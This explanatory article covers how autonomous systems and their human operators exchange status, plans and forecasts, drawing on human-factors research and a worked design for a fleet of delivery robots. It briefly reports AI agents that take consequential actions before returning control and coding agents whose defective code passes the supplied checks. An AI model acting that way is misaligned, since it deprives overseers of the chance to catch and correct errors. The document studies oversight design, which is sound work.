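# Two-way communication between an autonomous system and its operator: sharing status, plans and forecasts without overload

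## Why an autonomous system and its operator must keep each other informed

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for some stretch of time, towards goals that people have set. Examples include delivery robots, drones, driverless taxis and software agents that write code. Most still have an operator, a person who oversees one or more such systems and can instruct, correct or stop them. The operator and the system depend on each other for information. The operator usually cannot see what the system senses or work out what it is about to do, and the system has no access to most of what the operator knows, such as a change of priorities or a phone call about a closed road. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, were working on how to arrange this exchange decades before the present generation of AI, mostly in aircraft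 cockpits and industrial control rooms.

One operator might oversee 20 wheeled robots that deliver parcels and meals along the pavements of a town. Each robot plans its own route, crosses streets and steers round obstacles without help. The operator has a map and can view any robot's camera, change its destination, advise it when it is stuck, or halt it. If the operator divides each hour evenly, each robot gets three minutes of attention. For the other 57 minutes, the operator's knowledge of that robot depends on the messages it sends.

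### From steering to supervising

Someone who drives one robot with a joystick picks up information about it by driving. If the robot pulls to the left, the driver has to keep correcting, which shows that something is wrong with a wheel. Once the robot steers itself, the person no longer makes these corrections or learns from them. The person still has two duties, which Bainbridge identified in process plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983): checking that the automatic equipment works properly, and taking over, or calling someone who can, when it does not.

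Bainbridge, a psychologist, argued that people are bad at both monitoring an automated system and taking over from it, for reasons that have little to do with diligence. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down figures without taking them in. Taking over is even harder. Manual skill fades without practice, and so does the up-to-date understanding of the plant's state that lets an experienced operator act quickly. Operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that understanding, but an operator who has to rescue a robot from a tram track doesn't have that time.

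An autonomous system can also mask a fault by compensating for it. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes a 1985 incident in which the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated for the pull to the right until it reached its limit. By then the crew had no time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control.

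The more reliable and robust automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice critical information and intervene effectively when needed (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*). Researchers call this general problem the automation conundrum. Norman makes the same point in a later essay on automated cars, where he writes that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there".

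The evidence for the conundrum is good, though some studies have found exceptions. A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found that as machines take over more of a task, routine performance improves and the operator's workload falls, but the operator understands the situation less well and is less able to step back in. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested how well 204 students could step in during a simulated air traffic control task. For half the students, the software moved aircraft out of each other's way by itself. For the other half, it only highlighted pairs at the same height on converging paths, and the student had to judge whether they would conflict. In both groups the software missed 6 of 30 conflicts. Students with the more capable software took 12.1 seconds longer to fix the missed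 conflicts, although the two groups did not differ reliably in how many they fixed.

Because both versions worked 80% of the time, this result concerns how much the machine does and doesn't show what happens when it fails less often. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when the machine was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the job by hand. A designer therefore can't fully restore the operator's vigilance by making the system less reliable.

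Software agents produce the same pattern, and their failures are often harder to see. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six programming tasks each, with a coding agent to do the work. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They caught half of the hidden defects that came straight after an openly failed check, but only 1 of the 11 that came after a failed check and then one correct task. Those eleven tasks were done by only six people, but if the effect is real, a few minutes of correct work by the agent is enough to make people complacent.

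*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 152 of 695 incidents between people and AI agents outside the laboratory as undetected errors. In other incidents, the agent returned control only after it had begun or finished a consequential action, when noticing the problem would no longer have helped.

### Situation awareness and workload

The supervisor in these cases lacks situation awareness, which means seeing what is going on, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. These three levels come from a 1995 model by the engineer Mica Endsley, who called them perception, comprehension and projection. In the delivery fleet, the operator perceives that robot 7 has stopped, comprehends that it stopped because a parked van is blocking the dropped kerb, and projects that it will not have enough charge to get home if the van stays another ten minutes. A map with 20 moving dots can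 give the operator excellent perception but almost no comprehension or projection.

Workload is how much of a person's limited mental capacity a task takes up. It depends on more than the number of tasks, because the same alarm is more demanding for an operator who is already dealing with two robots stuck in a doorway. Operators can lose situation awareness when boredom lets their attention drift, but also when a high workload leaves them no spare capacity. In the air traffic experiment, each extra point of workload on a ten-point scale, measured against the person's own average, made students 1.75 times less likely to fix a conflict that the software had missed.

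Researchers have standard ways of measuring both:

- **SAGAT** (Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique): the experimenter freezes the task partway through and asks the operator factual questions about its state.
- **SART** (Situation Awareness Rating Technique): operators rate their own situation awareness.
- **NASA-TLX** (NASA Task Load Index): operators rate the workload of a task on six scales, among them mental demand, time pressure and frustration.
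- **Eye and pupil measures**: a camera records where the operator looks, how wide the pupils are and how far the eyelids open.

Self-ratings can be wrong, as the confident programmers show. Eye measures avoid this problem but are hard to interpret. *Factors Affecting the Situational Awareness of Armored Vehicle Occupants* reports that pupils and eyelid openings shrank under high automation, which suggests that attention was slipping. But eyelid openings also shrank when cues through two channels had raised situation awareness, so a smaller eyelid opening alone is weak evidence of inattention. Dissanayake and colleagues likewise found nothing in people's gaze that reliably predicted whether they would catch a defect.

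### Seeing into a system and seeing through it

The usual remedy for poor situation awareness is transparency, the degree to which the interface shows what the system is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. The word also has a nearly opposite meaning. Van de Merwe and colleagues explain that engineers who build remote-controlled robots call a system transparent when the operator can forget it is there. Fast video and good force feedback let the operator "see through" the machine to the place where it works. In research on supervision, transparency means "seeing into" the machine, which requires making the machine more noticeable.

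The delivery operator might want each kind of transparency at different moments. When steering a stranded robot off a kerb by hand, the operator wants to see the kerb as directly as possible. When the robot drives itself, the operator wants to know whether it has recognised the kerb and what it will do on reaching it, which even a perfect view of the kerb does not show. From here on, "transparency" means seeing into the system in this second sense.

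### From better feedback to communication in both directions

In a paper published by the Royal Society in 1990, Norman blamed accidents like that of the 747 on automation's failure to report what it was doing, not on automation itself. He compared a captain who hands the aircraft to the autopilot with one who hands it to the first officer. The two cases are alike for the captain, who is no longer flying in either. But a first officer who had to hold the wheel further and further over would have mentioned it, while the autopilot made the correction without alerting anyone.

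The autopilot did give feedback, as Norman acknowledges, but the cue was too faint to be useful. The autopilot works by turning the same control wheel that the pilots use, so anyone in the cockpit could have seen the wheel slowly turn. When Norman took part in a NASA simulator re-enactment of a similar case, a fuel leak, the second officer missed the tilted wheel despite having read the accident report.

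His other main example is a 1979 crash on Cape Cod that involved no automation. The first officer remarked that the approach was too low. The captain, who may already have been dead, did not answer, but the first officer saw nothing odd in this because the captain hardly ever answered. Silence is informative only when messages normally arrive regularly. If a robot transmits only when it is in trouble, its operator cannot tell whether all is well or its radio has failed. These case histories and thought experiments strongly support the claim that missing feedback can cause disaster, but they are weaker evidence that adding feedback would have prevented it.

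In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue that automation needs observability, meaning that people can see what it is doing and what it will do next, and directability, meaning that they can easily redirect it when they see a reason to. Directability adds communication from the operator to the system, which matters because an operator who can see a fault coming but cannot act on it is hardly better off.

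In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory gave observability more structure with the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. It follows Endsley's three levels and sorts what a system should report into current actions and plans, reasoning, and projected outcomes. The 2014 model covered only reports from machine to human. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues added communication from human to machine in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), reasoning that a machine cannot improve its plans without knowing the person's intent, constraints and overall objective.

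A limitation of the experiments behind the model also supports two-way communication. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, point out that each trial covered a single moment and had no bearing on the next. When conditions keep changing, both the human's and the machine's understanding of the situation go out of date and need correcting. Barnes and colleagues still keep the human as senior partner, who can change the machine's goals or overrule its plan.

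### What each message costs

More communication can also make the operator's job harder. Norman wrote that designers did not know how to make a machine comment on events as a good crew member does, and that their attempts either supplied too little information or turned the machine into a nagging "back-seat driver". Alarms were the worst example, because each instrument had its own threshold and its own buzzer. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which a computer's help made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. According to a U.S. Air Force report, a similar known problem of automation is that people take longer to decide when they have a decision aid, often without deciding more accurately.

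A message may add to an operator's workload or reduce it, and van de Merwe and colleagues give the reasoning for both. More information on the screen means more to read and fit together, but an operator who can see at once why a robot has stopped doesn't have to work it out. The layout of the display may matter as well as the amount of information on it. Even a message that takes no extra effort to process may make the operator more dependent on the automation. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis in which transparency raised people's dependence on the automation as well as their situation awareness.

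With software agents, the problem has largely shifted from too little information to too much. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe agents that generate plans, reasoning and intermediate results faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and that repeatedly stop to ask for permission. This leads to "approval fatigue", in which users keep approving requests but stop looking at what they approve. In principle such an agent is observable and directable, but its operator may know as little as the crew of the 747.

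The delivery operator faces the same choice on a smaller scale. If each of the 20 robots sends one status message a minute, a message arrives every three seconds, and nobody can read them all while helping a robot past a parked van. If each robot sends a message only when it stops, the operator hears nothing from a robot heading for a flooded underpass. The operator may have learned of the flood an hour ago, but the robot will keep going until it receives that news or sends the operator its route.

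## List what the operator needs to know

It is better to start from the operator's decisions than from the robot's data, because there is far too much data to show. Each delivery robot produces wheel speeds, motor temperatures, camera images, a map of nearby obstacles, a route and several rejected routes, and any of these could fill a panel on the screen. At any moment, the operator of the 20 robots can leave a given robot alone, advise it, give it a different task or stop it. The designer lists these options, works out what the operator must know to choose well among them, and only then picks the reports.

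### From decisions to reports

Leaving a robot alone is a decision, though an easy one to overlook because nothing visible happens. To do it safely, the operator needs evidence that the robot is making progress and that its radio link works. To advise the robot, the operator needs to know what has blocked it and what it has already tried. To give it a different task, the operator needs to know its charge, load and deadlines, and the same facts about any robot that could take its place. Before stopping a robot, the operator needs to know where it would come to rest, since a robot that halts halfway across a road may be in more danger than one that keeps moving.

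A simple test for a proposed report is to imagine it with two different contents and ask whether the operator would act differently. Decision theorists measure this as the value of information, which is the expected result of the best choice with the report minus the expected result of the best choice without it. Suppose a robot has a 5% chance of running out of charge on its way home. Fetching it would take 60 minutes of staff time, while a detour to a nearer charger takes 4 minutes. Without a forecast, the operator's best choice is to let every robot carry on, which loses an average of 3 minutes a trip. With a perfect forecast, the operator diverts only the robots that need it and loses an average of 0.2 minutes. The forecast therefore saves 2.8 minutes a trip, less the time it takes to read. If there were no charger and nothing else the operator could do, even a perfect forecast would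 have no value.

The test of whether a report could change a decision is too strict if the designer considers only the present moment. The plant operators Bainbridge describes came in early to learn the state of the plant before they had anything to decide, and a fleet operator needs some of the same background. Some reports also matter because they change how the operator should interpret other reports. For example, a dirty camera makes "path clear" less believable. So the system can leave a report available if it could change no decision, but should not send it to the operator unprompted.

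Designers also tend to guess wrong about what decisions the operator makes. McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues (2018), in the *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide*, recommend cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for identifying the critical decisions in a job and the cues, goals and strategies behind them. Their version is a 90-minute interview. In the first half hour, the interviewer describes the planned system and asks about the current job. The remaining hour covers topics such as anomalies, improvisation and what an experienced person notices that a novice would miss. The analysts then sort their notes by theme and turn them into requirements. The guide sets a bare minimum of three to five experts for each role.

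Its advice on vague answers is useful here. An operator may describe the job as "keeping an eye on them", but when asked about the last time she sent a robot somewhere else, she might recall checking the rain radar, information that no robot reports. The method's weakness is that experts know only the job they already do. Someone who has driven one robot by remote control may never have had to choose which of three stuck robots to help first.

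### Checking the list against published schemes

Several published schemes for sorting reports can help as checklists for finding what interviews miss. They don't specify how often to send a report or which reports matter most, so they can't replace the list of decisions.

The SAT model sorts reports by the kind of understanding they support: current actions and plans (Level 1), reasoning and the constraints behind it (Level 2), and projections, with their uncertainty and the plan's chance of success (Level 3). A designer can choose each SAT level separately, whereas Endsley's levels of situation awareness build on one another. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, points out that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its expected result. If a robot is rolling towards an open trench, the operator has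 to know that it will not turn, and can learn the reason later.

Sharing the system's reasoning is more useful when the operator knows something the system doesn't. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* gives the example of a system that lists three constraints behind its plan, so the operator can tell it to ignore one that no longer matters. A delivery robot might be taking a long detour because of a street closure that ended an hour ago. An operator who saw only the route wouldn't know what to correct.

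Where uncertainty belongs in the scheme is less settled. The original model puts it in Level 3, but later experimenters treated it as a separate layer. In one experiment, a simulated robotic mule carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Its basic display showed its location, resources and goal, what it perceived around it, and its estimate of what the soldiers were doing. Richer versions added the main reason for its current action, then its predicted use of resources, and finally uncertainty. As Bhaskara describes the display, some of the uncertainty concerned the predictions, but some concerned the current location of a hazard, which is not a forecast. This favours a separate layer, because a delivery robot can be unsure where it is or what is blocking it, as well as when it will arrive.

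The levels also overlap. Bhaskara's account of the model lists a system's record of past performance under both Level 2 and Level 3, since it can explain a choice and also qualify a forecast. Designers need not spend long deciding which level a report belongs to, as long as it is on the list.

Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, sorts reports by their subject instead. Under "robot-to-human" transparency, Lyons places what the robot conveys about itself and its surroundings:

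- its purpose and general rules of conduct, such as whether it would ever override an instruction (the intentional model)
- its current goal, progress, capabilities and errors (the task model)
- how it turns data into decisions (the analytical model)
- the terrain, weather, threats and time limits it faces (the environment model)

"Robot-of-human" transparency means the robot shows the person what it understands about them. This includes how the two divide the work (the teamwork model) and whether the person is tired, distressed or overloaded (the human state model).

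Lyons illustrates the task model with a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. The hovering makes sense to an operator who knows the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but it suggests a fault if the robot is supposed to be flying back to base. The operator therefore needs to know the robot's current goal as well as its position. The robot's purpose and methods of analysis change much less often, and Lyons suggests teaching them in training. The robot then doesn't need to include them in its messages, at least until a software update changes how it behaves.

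The 2014 SAT model had no clear place for the robot's understanding of the human. Its 2018 revision added one, drawing on Lyons's work. Showing this understanding to the operator lets them correct it when it is wrong. Suppose robot 7 is waiting at the parked van because it has wrongly registered that the operator is dealing with the problem. If the display shows this, the operator can see why the robot isn't looking for another way round. There is less reason to tell operators about their own state. A message that the operator is overloaded adds to the load, and it passes the decision test only if the operator can act on it, for example by handing five robots to a colleague.

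In more recent work on teams of people and AI systems, Endsley divides what the operator must know into the task and its surroundings, the AI system, and the teamwork between operator and system. This gives facts about the world as much weight as facts about the machine. For example, the operator needs to know about a flooded underpass even if no robot has sensed it. The news may come from the council or a weather service, so a designer who lists only what the robots can report will leave it out.

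Matthew Johnson and colleagues start from the steps of the job, using a method called coactive design. For each step, they ask who can do it, who could help, and what each party would then need from the other. The answers become requirements for observability, directability and predictability. Christoffersen and Woods asked for the first two. McDermott and colleagues include all three among their ten themes. They limit observability to what the system is doing relative to progress on the task, while predictability covers the system's future intentions and where the situation will go if nothing changes.

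Observability overlaps with SAT Levels 1 and 2, and predictability with Level 3. Directability doesn't correspond to a SAT level because it concerns what the operator can do. It still adds items to the list of reports, since an operator who wants to redirect a robot must know which commands it will accept at that moment and whether the last one arrived. Predictability can remove items from the list. If robots always pull in to the wall when they lose their route, nobody needs a message explaining why one has done so.

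### What designers tend to leave out

Even a list checked against these schemes may still cover only normal operation. The items most often missing are the limits of the robot's competence, degraded sensors, changes of mode, and who is now responsible for what, probably in part because they rarely come up in demonstrations.

A limit of competence is a condition under which the system performs badly even though nothing has broken. In another of Lyons's search-and-rescue examples, the robot warns that its sensors are less reliable at finding signs of life in mountains. Because the warning comes early, the operator can still send a different machine, send people, or let the robot continue and expect less of it. In the delivery fleet, a robot might give a similar warning when its route leads into the crowd leaving a football match.

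Degraded sensors are harder to report because the robot may not detect them. A camera with mud on its lens still delivers an image, and software that finds no obstacle in that image may report a clear path. On the map, this robot looks the same as one with a clean lens on an empty pavement. The display should distinguish "nothing there" from "unable to tell", and the control station can run its own checks, such as comparing the distance travelled according to the robot's wheels with the distance according to its satellite position. Lyons accepts that self-monitoring may be highly complex for some tasks, but expects that people could judge much more easily when to rely on a robot that can identify its own mistakes.

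A mode is a setting that changes how the system responds to the same situation. Suppose a robot in normal mode crosses a road when it finds a gap in the traffic, but in assisted mode waits for the operator's approval. If the operator has missed the switch to assisted mode, the robot and the operator each wait for the other. The reverse mistake is worse, because an operator who believes the robot will wait may not be watching when it crosses. Lyons therefore wants the robot to show which tasks it is responsible for, which belong to the human, and its current level of autonomy. He also wants operators to be able to switch between levels, which makes such a display more necessary because they can lose track of the current level each time it changes.

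Responsibility can also change without a change of mode. When the operator advises robot 7 to go around the van on the road, the operator may assume that the robot is still watching for cars, while its designers assumed that the operator would check before sending it there. The designers have to decide in advance who watches for cars, and the system has to show the operator this when the operator gives the advice.

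### The list for 20 delivery robots

The table applies the procedure to nine possible reports. The system sends a "pushed" report unasked and draws the operator's attention to it. An "always visible" report stays on the display, and an "on request" report appears only when the operator asks for it. The times are design estimates for robots that move at a brisk walking pace, and they would need checking on a real fleet.

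| Report | Decision it serves | Goes stale after | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, progress and time of last contact | Leave alone | 10 seconds | Always visible; the control station pushes an alert if contact stops |
| Blocked: by what, and what the robot has tried | Advise | 1–2 minutes, as obstacles move | Pushed |
| Planned route | Advise or re-task | The next change of plan | Always visible; pushed if it meets a known closure |
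| Charge expected on arrival, with its uncertainty | Re-task | 5 minutes, or any delay | On request; pushed if the robot may not get home |
| Degraded sensor or limit of competence, and what the robot can no longer do reliably | Re-task or stop | The next sensor check | Pushed when it affects the current route |
| Current mode, and who is responsible for the next move | All four | Immediately on a change | Always visible; pushed when a duty passes to the operator |
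| Where the robot would come to rest if halted now | Stop | 1–2 seconds | Always visible beside the stop control of the selected robot |
| Reasons for the current route | Advise or re-task | The next change of plan | On request |
| Deliveries completed today | None during the shift | End of the day | On request |

Several rows have two forms of delivery because the same information can be background at one value and urgent at another. The operator has nothing to decide if a robot expects to get home with 40% of its charge, but does if it expects to have only 2%. The designer therefore has to choose a threshold as well as a report. Norman's complaint about cockpit alarms, each with its own threshold and buzzer, is a reason not to choose the thresholds one at a time.

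The control station has to raise the alert for lost contact, since a robot can't report that its own radio has failed. For the same reason, the time of last contact belongs next to the robot's position. At 6 kilometres an hour, a robot covers about 17 metres in ten seconds, enough to put it across a road from where the map shows it.

Showing the age of a report is not always enough. In experiments with RoboLeader, software that recommended route changes for a simulated convoy, some participants saw the reason for a change, such as dense fog ahead, and others also saw that the information was an hour old. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that when participants knew little about the alternative route, adding the time made their decisions worse, about as bad as when they were given no reason at all. This is probably because fog reported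 an hour ago might since have cleared or thickened. For a blocked pavement, "last seen two minutes ago, robot checking again now" would probably help the operator more than a timestamp alone, although the experiments did not test that wording.

The row on deliveries completed shows how the decision test works. The figure can't help the operator choose between advising robot 7 and stopping it, so the operator doesn't need to see it during the shift. A manager may well want it on the main screen, but it can go in a report at the end of the day. If the operator could slow the fleet down once the day's quota was met, the figure would inform a decision and the row would change.

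### What official texts require

Official rules for interfaces cover some of the same points in much more general terms. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) applies to weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions. It exempts unarmed platforms, so it would not cover a delivery robot even on a military base. It requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, "transparent feedback on system status", and clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its operators intended must end it or get further input from the operator. In the table's terms, that request for input is a report the system must push.

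The wording of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* has moved towards the division of responsibility between operator and system. The 2012 edition called for "traceable" feedback, which the 2023 edition changed to "transparent". The 2023 edition also gives the example of an interface that clearly indicates which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), President Trump issued the memorandum on 5 June and it could signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. The update was due by 3 September 2026, so anyone designing to the 2023 text should check whether a newer edition has replaced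 it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that may or may not include a given delivery robot. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system in a safe state, and must remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on automation. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

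Article 14 is closer to this section's procedure than the Directive is, because it names what a person must be able to do and leaves the designer to work out the reports. Its requirement for a safe state supports the row on where a robot would come to rest, and its requirement that a person understand the system's limitations supports the row on sensors and competence. The Directive is more explicit about who does what. Neither limits how old a report may be. A console that updated each robot's position every ten minutes would arguably give feedback on system status, though a robot could travel a kilometre between updates.

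## Decide how much of the system's reasoning to show

In the table for the delivery fleet, a robot's reasons for its route appear only when the operator clicks. The designer could instead always show them, on the theory that an operator who sees why a robot chose a street will notice bad reasons. Researchers have been testing that theory since about 2014. In most experiments, people who saw more of a system's reasoning used its advice better and found the work no harder. A few experiments found no benefit or some harm, so the designer needs to know which results are likely to hold for one person watching 20 robots.

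### Judging one proposal at a time

Mercado and colleagues (2016) asked people to defend a military base with unmanned vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. A software agent proposed plans, and the participant picked the best one. The researchers based three displays on the SAT model. The first gave the basic plan (Level 1), the second added the agent's reasoning (Level 2), and the third also gave its projections and uncertainty (Level 3). Van de Merwe and colleagues report in their review that people accepted good plans and rejected bad ones more often when the display gave them more information. Neither the NASA-TLX nor a range of eye measures showed a rise in workload. Accuracy also rose with more information in a second experiment on much the same task. Because the third display added projections and uncertainty together, we can't tell from this design which of the two helped.

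A group at the University of Western Australia has since run a series of experiments on a similar choice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students each completed 200 missions, choosing in each one which of two unmanned vehicles to send to a search area. Each vehicle had scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it, and the weight of each score changed from mission to mission. Conditions along a vehicle's path, such as rain, also affected its scores. An automated adviser recommended one vehicle, and the student had up to 25 seconds to accept that advice or pick the other. The advice was right 75% of the time.

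For half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the adviser gave each score. For the other half, it also showed which vehicle the adviser rated better on each score, with bar graphs of the results. Symbols above the bars showed the conditions the adviser had taken into account, along with the amounts it had added or subtracted. Students could therefore catch mistakes in the adviser's working. If the adviser had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing, and if it had misjudged the rain's effect, the number was wrong. In a tenth of the missions where the advice was right, the working contained a mistake too small to matter, which stopped students from rejecting the advice whenever they saw an error.

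The fuller display raised the hit rate, the share of correct advice that people accept, from about 86% to 91% in the averages that Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft give. Students also reached correct decisions in 10.7 seconds instead of 11.7, and rated their workload 4.2 instead of 4.5 on a ten-point scale. With an adviser that is right 75% of the time, these figures imply that students chose the right vehicle in about 86.5% of missions with the fuller display and 82.5% with the plainer one.

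In practice missions without an adviser, the same students had been right 82–84% of the time and taken about 14 seconds. They were beginners then, so the practice scores probably understate how well they could have done alone later. Even so, the adviser with the plainer display seems to have made them faster but not more accurate.

About half the students also saw how confident the adviser was in each piece of advice. They had learned in training that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. Overall, this information made no difference to accuracy, speed, workload or trust. The students did pay attention to it, but it had two effects that roughly cancelled out. When the adviser was highly confident rather than somewhat confident, they accepted more of its right advice (91% against 87%) but caught less of its wrong advice (64% against 74%).

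This is partly because a student with no time to check should accept advice that is right 60% of the time, just as they should accept advice that is right 90% of the time. The label can improve the choice only if it prompts a more careful check. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had better results when they showed pilots how confident an aid was in its advice about ice on the aircraft. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft point out that the aid's low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots did well to reject it. Showing a delivery robot's confidence is most useful if the operator should act differently when that confidence is low.

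### Why more reasoning leads people to agree

Showing students the adviser's reasoning did not reliably change the correct rejection rate, which is the share of wrong advice that people refuse. The rate was 72% with the plainer display and 73% with the fuller one, so students still accepted more than a quarter of the bad advice. Almost all of the gain came from accepting good advice more often. Some tendency to accept advice makes sense when the adviser is right three times in four, but it is harmful when bad advice sends a robot into a flooded underpass. A test has to separate this tendency from a real ability to tell good advice from bad.

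Other experiments have had mixed results on whether showing more reasoning helps people reject wrong advice. Mercado's participants refused more of the bad plans when they saw more reasoning. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, cited by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, people who saw more reasoning refused less of the wrong advice and became worse at telling right advice from wrong.

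One likely cause is that people treat an explanation as a substitute for checking. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could verify an adviser's recommendation with a calculator, at a small cost to their pay. Those who saw more of its reasoning verified less, and their decisions were no more accurate. Professionals may do the same. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment in which airline pilots, working as ground operators, checked a flight planner's proposed diversions less when it showed more of its reasoning.

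Giving operators the system's information without a recommendation would make them check it more carefully, but probably wouldn't make their decisions more accurate. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) varied separately whether people received extra information and whether they received a recommendation. People scrutinised the extra information more when they had no recommendation, and a recommendation made them worse at noticing when the system's information was wrong. However, the extra information significantly improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it.

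Telling people to be careful has not worked either. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), a message to take their time and check the display did not improve accuracy among participants whose trust in the adviser was inappropriate. A fuller display, by contrast, improved accuracy and speed and lowered workload.

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and reported more workload. The fuller display improved accuracy overall but did not offset the harm from the shorter deadline. A short deadline is therefore a poor reason to leave the explanation out of a proposal.

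The form of the explanation may be part of the problem. When the Western Australian adviser overlooked a condition, the graph showed this by omitting a symbol, which the student could notice only by comparing the graph with the map or the list of alerts. A control station could make this comparison for the delivery operator and display "this route ignores the closure of Mill Lane", though only for closures it had on record. None of these experiments tested such a warning, but it would at least direct attention to the likely error, while a graph of the robot's calculations mostly directs attention to what the robot did consider.

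### Supervising several tasks at once

A delivery operator also has to watch many robots that have not requested anything. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) studied busier work with 24 qualified Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. In each of four ten-minute sessions, the aviators had to put out warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a drifting circle on a target and balance fuel tanks, all at once. Software estimated their workload and could take over any of these tasks, performing them about as well as a novice or slightly better.

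In half the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload, the thresholds at which the software would act, and some settings for how it made decisions. In the other half, the aviators saw only the switches for each job. The researchers also varied how jobs passed between the aviator and the software. In a voluntary handoff, the software suggested a change and the aviator decided. In a forced handoff, the software took the job or gave it back without asking.

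Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload, and that aviators had better comprehension and projection without it. Their own averages support only the part about comprehension:

| Average result | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
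| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning lights score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Rated workload (NASA-TLX) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Higher is better in every row except rated workload. The researchers made the performance scores negative so that a higher value always meant more workload, but the table shows them with their original signs. The aviators did better with the panel on multitasking and the warning lights, the only individual workload measures with a statistically reliable difference. Their workload ratings hardly differed. Projection was also much better with the panel.

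Even if the column headings were swapped by mistake, the results would not support the conclusion. Projection would then be better without the panel, as the researchers say, but comprehension would be better with it. Until someone resolves the conflict, the study is weak evidence that showing a system's reasoning adds to workload.

The result on handoffs is firmer. Comprehension and radio scores were higher when handoffs were voluntary, with or without the panel. Part of the gain in comprehension may be memory, because one question was about which jobs the software had taken over, and an aviator who had made the switch would naturally know. The effect is still useful for a fleet operator, who is more likely to remember being responsible for robot 7 after agreeing to take it over than after the console made the change on its own.

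Vogl and colleagues recommend showing the system's reasoning only in certain phases of a flight or on request. They tested neither arrangement, since the panel that displayed the reasoning was either present for a whole session or absent.

Nuclear control rooms are a closer match to supervising a fleet. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed operators in a full nuclear plant simulator. This account follows Van de Merwe and colleagues. In the first two experiments, the automation controlled individual plant components. The more transparent displays marked its activity beside the relevant component, with separate displays for detail and some spoken messages. With these displays, operators responded faster to faults, detected more deviations, met more of their goals and found the task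 less complex. In the second experiment, they also had better situation awareness when the system reported both what had failed and why than when it reported only what had failed.

In the third experiment, one program ran a cold start of the whole plant. Operators with the more transparent version had extra displays that listed the program's current step, alerts, upcoming actions and history. Their situation awareness and workload did not change. They noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less often than operators without these displays. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not keep up with both the plant and the program, and that the extra displays drew their attention away from the plant.

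### Why the experiments disagree

Average results don't settle how much reasoning to show. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports a pooled analysis of the Western Australian experiments, which found that fuller displays improved accuracy and trust and reduced decision time and workload. Those experiments all used the same task, so this is good evidence about that task. Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis found no reliable average gain in performance. Both results can be true, because an average across different kinds of work can hide gains in some and losses in others.

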